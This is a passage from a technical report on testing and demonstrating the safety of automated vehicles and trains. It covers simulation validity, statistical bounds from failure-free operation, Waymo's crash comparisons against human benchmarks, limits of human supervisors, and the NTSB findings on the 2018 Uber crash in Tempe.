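All these estimates describe the simulated world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways in which a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if the system passes in simulation and fails in reality, and false alarms if the reverse happens. They call for benchmarks that pair simulated runs with physical ones and report both kinds of disagreement. An illustrative result for 100 pairs might be:

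| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 6 |

The simulator agrees with the track in 86 cases, which sounds respectable, but it missed four of the ten real failures.

Such evidence is scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% reported some form of measurement or validation. The measures covered sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, but only 61 studies used more than one of these kinds, and just three used all four. Even those studies may not have established whether a difference in the images changed the driving and then the test result. Agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either matches reality, because both may contain the same error.

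The Michigan group tuned the error rates of the simulated human drivers in its traffic simulator to match real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 times for real drivers in Michigan. This close match mainly shows that the tuning worked, and does not establish how people would react to a driverless car.

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports that vehicle paths on its platform, which mixes real and virtual elements, closely matched real ones. This is useful evidence, but small errors can still change the outcome of a close case. If a simulator leaves out a braking delay of 0.1 seconds, a train travelling at 120 km/h needs over 3 metres more to stop than the simulation shows, so a train that stops 2 metres short of a person in simulation would hit them on the track.

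Sensor performance needs its own comparison between simulated and real conditions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes judging simulated rain by its effect on perception as well as by its physical properties. For example, if a setting of 20 millimetres per hour shortens a detector's range only as much as real rain of 10 millimetres per hour, engineers who rely on the setting will overestimate the severity of the rain they tested by a factor of two.

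A simulator may model braking accurately and rain poorly, so its developers have to state what each part is good for. The UN's global regulation on automated driving requires track and road tests, and manufacturers must also document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to the amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). How accurate a simulation must be to replace a physical test remains unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the outstanding issues from a UN workshop on the subject.

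### Synthetic images and generated worlds

A detector may respond differently to a rendered person than to a real one, because the rendered edges are too clean or the simulated sensor noise is wrong. To measure the difference, engineers can rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. The Virtual KITTI data set allows this comparison for object tracking in traffic. As with a converted model, engineers should compare the results person by person, not only in total.

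The risk is greatest when developers use the same image generator for training and testing. The detector may then score well because it has learned how that generator renders people. Testing on real images would reveal this, so synthetic images are safer as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement.

Newer simulators generate images with a learned "world model", which predicts what the camera would see next if the vehicle braked or steered. These images can look more like real footage than conventional computer graphics, and unlike a recording, they respond to the vehicle's actions. But a conventional simulator stores the exact position of every person, whereas in a world model's images a person may fade or change size between frames. If the world model was trained on the same footage as the detector, both may also lack examples of people lying on the track, so the test would miss this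 weakness in the detector.

Realistic appearance is weak evidence that a simulation is a valid test. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better image quality can leave a system's behaviour unchanged. They also classify generated observations as synthetic even if the generator learned from real measurements. One participant in *In the Driver's Seat* warned that critical scenarios created by AI can become unrealistic, and another found the realism of images and laser scans hard to assess.

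### What a closed track adds

On a closed track, engineers can test real cameras, computers and brakes with dummies in place of people. They can measure delays and stopping distances and use the results to correct the values assumed in a simulator. They can also add virtual traffic, as Feng and colleagues did. But if engineers feed in the virtual vehicles after the perception stage, the test does not show whether the cameras would have detected them.

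Track tests are slow. With one pass every five minutes, the 30,000 encounters needed for the train's target would take 104 days of continuous running, even if every pass counted as an independent example. The Michigan group put a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software through two of the 14 skill tests. The car passed both, but the researchers describe this as a demonstration that the method works on a track, not a full assessment of the car. Track time is best spent repeating selected simulated runs, especially near misses, to check whether the simulated results were correct.

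### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs on a vehicle in normal service but has no control over it. A driver operates the train while the detector processes live images, and engineers record when the system would have braked. This exposes the detector to real weather, dirt on the lens and people at no added risk. It also provides a count of the obstacles trains encounter, and the train's target depends on that count.

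Shadow mode measures false alarms particularly well, because every hour on clear track tests for them. If the detector would have braked without cause 20 times in 1,000 hours, engineers will find out within weeks. Misses are harder to find. Engineers can look for cases where the driver braked and the detector reported nothing, but if both overlooked a person, the log looks the same as one from an ordinary journey. A second sensor or a later review of the video can recover some of these cases.

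The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the system had been in control. When a car brakes, the driver behind may swerve or another driver may move into the gap ahead, but a recording in which the car didn't brake won't include these reactions. The problem is smaller for a train because it follows a fixed path. After five seconds of braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, it would be only 10 metres behind its recorded position, so the recorded images remain a fair guide for a while.

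Shadow mode provides few of the encounters that matter most. At the illustrative rate, a fleet of 100 trains, each running ten hours a day, would meet about 365 obstacles a year and take 82 years to meet 30,000.

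## Demonstrating reliability from operating experience

A long record of use without failures is the most direct evidence that a system is reliable. Collecting it is slow, because the rarer failures must be, the longer the system has to run without one before the record is strong evidence.

### The zero-failure rule

The calculation that gave 30,000 test examples for the train's detector also gives a general rule for operating records. After *n* independent encounters without a miss, the highest miss rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

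(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials, hours or miles without a failure, engineers can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per trial, hour or mile. The claim can still be wrong, since a system with a failure rate of exactly 3/*n* would show no failures about one time in 20.

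At one obstacle per 1,000 train-hours, the 30,000 encounters needed for the train's target take 30 million train-hours, or about eight years for 1,000 trains each running ten hours a day. Dividing 3 by the tolerated rate of 10⁻⁷ collisions per train-hour gives the same total, so it doesn't depend on the uncertain encounter rate. If obstacles were ten times rarer, the detector could miss ten times the share of them and would need only 3,000 encounters without a miss, but those encounters would happen a tenth as often.

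*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show a death rate no higher than that, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so around 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

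Google's driverless cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years, always with a person ready to take over, when Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. That conclusion has held up, because although Waymo now covers 275 million miles in well under two years, it can do so only because it already carries passengers. Its record can help show whether starting a service was the right decision, but that evidence was not available when the decision was made.

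### What one failure does to the bound

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, two failures to 6.3 and three to 7.8. If the train's detector misses one obstacle in 30,000, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1.0 to 1.6 in 10,000. To meet the target again, the detector needs about 17,000 more encounters without a miss, or 17 million more train-hours. One death would raise Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

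In practice, the developers would also change the detector to prevent a repeat. If they keep the old record and leave out the miss, they assume that the change worked and did no harm elsewhere. If they start again from zero, they need another 30 million train-hours. Developers usually compromise by arguing that most of the old evidence still applies, but that argument can't be checked with the zero-failure rule.

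Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate of driverless cars to within 20%, rather than only putting a limit on it, would require enough driving for about 96 deaths to occur. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would need to drive even farther because deaths would be less frequent.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, for different degrees of improvement over human drivers. It objects that all these models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy matters for records with fewer than about 30 deaths, but makes little difference for a record with 96.

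### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers learned before the test, which Bayesian inference can include. Assessors start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it as the results come in. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and a mathematically convenient prior may be optimistic in ways that no evidence supports.

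*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Xingyu Zhao and others developed the method for safety-critical software. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

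A simple case shows how it works. Before the test, assessors believe with probability *θ* that the detector's miss rate is no higher than some very low value *ε*. They want to show that it is no higher than the target *p*. The worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above *p*, where the detector fails the target but is most likely to pass the test anyway. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the target is at least:

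*θ*e^(−*εn*) ÷ [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = [ln 19 − ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*))] ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

For the train, *p* is one in 10,000. If the prior belief concerns a miss rate of one in 100,000 or lower, the results are:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 21,000 |
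| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior confidence of 90% cuts the test from 30 million train-hours to 8.3 million. With 50%, the test is slightly longer than the zero-failure rule requires. With 95%, the assessors need no test because they have already assumed more than they set out to show.

A miss during the test lowers confidence much more here than under the zero-failure rule. The worst prior can now put its 90% on a detector that never misses, and one miss rules that detector out. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero unless the assessors can also justify a lower limit on the miss rate. With a lower limit of one in a million, they would need about 54,000 encounters including the miss, compared with 47,000 under the simpler rule.

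The reduction therefore depends on the evidence behind the 90%. For conventional software, assessors can point to traced requirements and to years of service by similar systems. They may also argue that a small program has some chance of containing no faults, which nobody could seriously claim for a network that interprets camera images. Learning assurance produces plenty of evidence about a trained detector but no probability. Simulation produces numbers, but their accuracy depends on the simulator's.

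Like the zero-failure rule, the simple calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those in later service. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops a method that doesn't assume independence. For a trained component, the method is probably more useful for showing how much someone must believe before testing than for shortening the test.

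### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

Waymo has published by far the largest record of driverless operation. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of total mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. The results therefore provide no evidence about freeways, from which California later barred Waymo's driverless cars.

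The next adjustment is for place. Suppose human drivers crash eight times per million miles in the centre of a city and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.5. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 6.5. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by its own mileage there. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

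Under-reporting also affects comparisons with human drivers. Driverless-car companies have to report every injury crash, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 to correct for this raises the human benchmark by 47%. Waymo applies the correction to its broadest category, crashes with any reported injury, but not to serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it has no estimate of under-reporting. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities.

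Waymo's comparison with human drivers also uses crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. A crash between two human drivers is one crash, but the human mileage total includes both vehicles' miles, while Waymo's total includes only its own. Crashes in police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's figure with human crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

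### Results by severity

The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

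Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are derived from its published percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
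|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

These totals include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault. The reduction varies by crash type. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169, a reduction of only 48%. This may be partly because a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

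Deaths are harder to assess. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The fleet has therefore only just driven far enough for a record without deaths to start to be useful evidence about safety. Waymo includes fatal crashes in the top row but does not report them separately, because it has too few miles to detect a difference.

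The 95% upper bound is between 1.1 and 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, depending on how many of the three crashes in that row were fatal. So the record does not yet show a lower death rate than the national one. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation is the company's own, and it tests whether the software repeats human mistakes, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

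### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo has a stake in the result, and its staff choose the methods and write most of the papers. But the company publishes the crash identifiers and mileage behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, and it risks enforcement action if it leaves crashes out of its federal reports.

Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. Choosing a different benchmark would change the results more than any plausible error in the counts. Waymo says that it is measuring the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both points are fair, but they don't show how Waymo compares with sober drivers.

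In a rough stress test, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74% without the correction for under-reporting. If bad drivers also caused half of the remaining human crashes but accounted for almost none of the mileage, Waymo would still have had 47% fewer injury crashes than the other human drivers.

Critics also object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes many old ones. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. That is unlikely to be the full explanation. Waymo estimates that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce crashes overall by only about an eighth.

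Third-party insurance claims are a more direct measure of the crashes that the software caused, because they depend on who was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The study adds a different kind of data, but it is not a fully independent check because Waymo took part.

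Some Waymo cars also travel with nobody inside, which must account for part of the fall in injuries but not for the same 82% fall in crashes that deployed an airbag, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends almost entirely on the smaller record, which is Waymo's. Three serious crashes leave a wide uncertainty interval around its crash rate, however many miles human drivers cover. Infobae therefore makes a common mistake when it says that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

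### Independent analyses

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own classification of the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, only 22% met that standard.

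Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes gives an interval of about 60% to 76% for that reduction. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure.

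The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If they counted too few and the correct number was 128, the reduction would be 37%. It would disappear only if they had missed more than two thirds of the crashes that belonged in the count. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where IIHS found a 35% reduction and Waymo found a 90% reduction in injury crashes. They don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods. The human benchmark may also explain part of the difference. Waymo reports that its own injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Much of the 90% therefore depends on whether human drivers crash that often on the streets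 where Waymo operates.

Researchers have also tried comparing automated cars with someone other than the average driver, or without using mileage. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared them with Uber drivers in San Francisco, who do the same job as a robotaxi. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the Uber drivers did. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state at that point, so the study could show little about driverless operation.

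*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. If Waymo's cars avoid intersection crashes better than other kinds, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and they do. This supports Waymo's account of which crashes its cars avoid. It doesn't show that they crash less often overall, because a company whose cars crashed twice as often as people could have the same mix.

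### New cities, new software and rare disasters

An operating record is evidence about the places and software that produced it. Waymo's analysis covers five metropolitan areas with little snow, but Infobae reports that the company operates in more than ten US cities. Evidence builds up slowly in a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time. The zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

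The published total also combines every software version since the service began, though more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Subtracting Waymo's previous edition, which ended in March, isolates the latest quarter. In those 50.7 million miles, the cars had 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, and no new serious crashes. The drop in injury crashes is small enough to be chance, and the count of serious crashes may rise because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. Still, these figures show no sign that newer software is worse.

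Good results from one quarter can't show that the next release or the next vehicle will perform as well. In July 2026 Waymo began driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The company bases its claim that a new version is safe enough on a separate review before release, and uses the crash record as a later check on that review.

Rare disasters are the most serious gap in evidence from operating experience. Suppose a software fault causes one accident every 500 million miles, and each accident kills 20 people. That would add four deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Yet the chance of seeing no such accident in 271.3 million miles is about 58%. This calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the miles as independent. About 4,000 cars share the same software, so a bad update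 or a cyberattack could affect all of them on the same day, even after hundreds of millions of uneventful miles.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual failures and minor incidents. The averages are good evidence about common crashes, but they can't replace hazard analysis for events that have not happened yet.

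### What other operators publish

No other robotaxi company provides a record comparable to Waymo's. US companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive or whether a person was supervising. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

The crash counts are nearly useless without mileage and severity. IIHS identified ten crashes serious enough to report to the police that involved Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Over 2 million miles, that would be five per million miles, worse than the human figure. Over 10 million, it would be one per million, better than Waymo's. Raw counts are also misleading for Waymo because they include minor contact. Infobae reports 797 crashes in six months under a federal definition that covers any physical contact. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's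 speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, reported its mileage to California. From about 750,000 driverless miles, Chen and Shladover calculated a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in the same city. Another company therefore can't use Waymo's results as evidence for its own system. IIHS president David Harkey thinks current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

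## Human supervisors on board and in control rooms

Developers who cannot yet show that a system is reliable enough on its own often add a person to watch it. On the driverless regional train, this person might be an attendant in the front cab. The added safety depends on what the attendant is asked to do, because people do some kinds of supervision well and others badly.

### Four roles

| Role | Example | What the person needs | How it usually fails |
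|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An air traffic controller accepts or rejects a suggested route | Evidence other than the suggestion, and time to weigh it | The person accepts nearly everything |
| Monitoring, with power to intervene | A test driver watches an automated car | Constant attention and controls within reach | The person looks away or notices too late |
| Taking over on request | A driver resumes control when the car asks | Early warning, time to grasp the situation, practised manual skill | The person takes over late or badly |
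| Setting limits in advance | A railway restricts the train to 40 km/h in fog | Knowledge of the system's weaknesses, authority to restrict service | Something happens that the limits don't cover |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks these needs down further. To monitor a system, a person has to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must still be an action that would help. An attendant on a train travelling at 120 km/h who spots someone 300 metres ahead may meet every condition except the last, because the train cannot stop in that distance.

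Approving each action is hard to do well when the system is usually right. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 suggested routes are unsafe, and a controller rejects 90% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. The controller stops nine unsafe routes but also rejects about 500 safe ones. Nearly every rejection is a mistake, so a controller who learns from experience will tend to reject fewer routes.

Setting limits in advance, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, requires no quick reactions. The decision can take days and draw on many people's knowledge, but the limits protect only against conditions that somebody has recognised as dangerous.

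### Watching for rare failures

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied monitoring for the Royal Air Force, which was concerned that radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), cadets watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

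Train attendants have more to look at than a blank dial, so these percentages do not apply directly to them. But the cadets had about two dozen signals an hour to keep them alert. If a train meets one obstacle per 1,000 hours and its detector misses one in 100, the attendant has to catch one miss per 100,000 hours, or about one every 62 years for someone who works 1,600 hours a year.

Steady reliability makes people worse at noticing an automatic system's failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers to track a target and manage fuel on a flight simulator while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all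 the failures, so the other tasks were a major cause of the misses.

A detector that misses one person in 100 would miss 100 people in 10,000. An attendant who caught 33% of those misses would leave 67 people undetected, and one who caught 82% would leave 18. To meet the illustrative target of one undetected person in 10,000, the attendant would have to catch 99% of the misses.

### Accepting wrong advice

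Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of one's own checks. It can cause people to miss a problem the machine has not reported, or to act on a false report.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested both errors with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. On the six occasions when the aid failed to report a real event, the students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

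Automation bias also affects experienced operators. In a simulator study reported in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures. Pilots also shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong.

Metzger and Parasuraman found a more mixed result among air traffic controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). They gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid. The aid could still prevent more accidents than it caused, depending on how often it failed. But the controller's errors are not independent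 of the aid's, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two error rates in a fault tree.

### Taking back control

If an automated driving system detects that it has reached its limits and asks the driver to take over, the driver does not have to notice the failure but still needs time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It measured the time from an alert, or from a visible hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

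Much of this range reflects how much time drivers had. People who have longer to respond usually take longer, because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. In experiments that changed one condition at a time, the average effects were:

| Change | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 seconds |
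| Second take-over instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Sound instead of a visual-only alert | −1.41 seconds (few studies) |

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. It predicts 2.15 seconds for an urgent situation with an audible alert and a driver doing a visual task. Holding a device multiplies that time by 1.26, and nearby traffic that the driver has to consider multiplies it by 1.20. Together they raise the prediction to about 3.25 seconds. The driver's age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious or less absorbed in other activities.

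*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies the competing tasks by their visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. In the larger review, auditory and mental demands had no clear effect on average takeover time. Having to return a hand to the wheel seems to delay drivers more than mental distraction does.

The average take-over time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers. If take-over times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about 2% of drivers would need more than 7 seconds and one in 370 would need more than 10. This distribution would not apply to sleeping drivers. Because averages hide these slow responses, Zhang and colleagues warn that theirs cannot establish a safe warning time.

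Response times in everyday use are probably longer than those measured in the studies. Only five studies used a real car, and in 92 the same people drove under several conditions, so many participants had practised. Quick responses can also be poor ones, because drivers under time pressure sometimes brake or steer too hard.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car normally waits at least 10 seconds after requesting that the driver take over, then begins a safe stop if the driver has not responded. A train should start braking before it requests a human response. At 120 km/h, delaying braking by 2.72 seconds would extend its stopping distance by 91 metres, from 694 to 785 metres.

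### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate. They also leave people to monitor the automation, which vigilance research suggests nobody can do well for long.

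Bainbridge also argued that operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it. But the automation usually hands over control when something unusual has happened, so the operators then need more skill than before. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

If a computer makes a decision because it can consider more information, faster, than a person can, a human supervisor cannot verify that decision in real time. At best, the supervisor can judge whether the result looks plausible.

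*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Practising landings by hand would therefore maintain only some of the skills a pilot needs in an emergency.

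One reply to Bainbridge is that automation can make the whole system safer even if it makes the person a worse backup. Airliners have become more automated and much safer since 1983. Many other things also improved over that period, so the trend does not show how much automation contributed, but it does show that poor monitoring need not cancel out the benefits. Bainbridge did not claim otherwise, and she proposed better displays, alarms and regular practice.

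Another objection concerns the word "complacency". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove that an operator was careless. A person watching several instruments should look less often at the most reliable one, and will sometimes miss a failure even when checking them in the best possible pattern. This is a fair defence of operators, but it strengthens the case against relying on them, because telling sensible people to try harder will not help much if they still miss rare failures.

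Designers can also avoid the problem by removing the human backup, as Waymo and driverless metros do. The vehicle must then be able to stop safely on its own, and its developers must show that it is reliable without counting on a person to intervene.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV that drove itself while an employee behind the wheel monitored it. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, published as NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the final seconds:

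| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar output switches between "other" and "vehicle"; system predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
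| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in the path; holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Steers left |

The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

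The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But each time the system changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered them.

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not warn her that an emergency had begun. When the second ended, the system did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only reduce the impact.

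The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off. Uber's system disabled them whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate the braking's performance. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also found, in a closed-track test, that a standard car would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

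Records showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, supervision and precautions against complacency as contributing factors.

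Uber relied on the operator to cover for weaknesses it knew its system had, but gave her little help to stay attentive. It had removed the second employee from its cars about five months earlier, expecting one person to watch the road and also record events, which a tablet had made easier. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, often enough for the work to become routine.

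Uber's cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the previous year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

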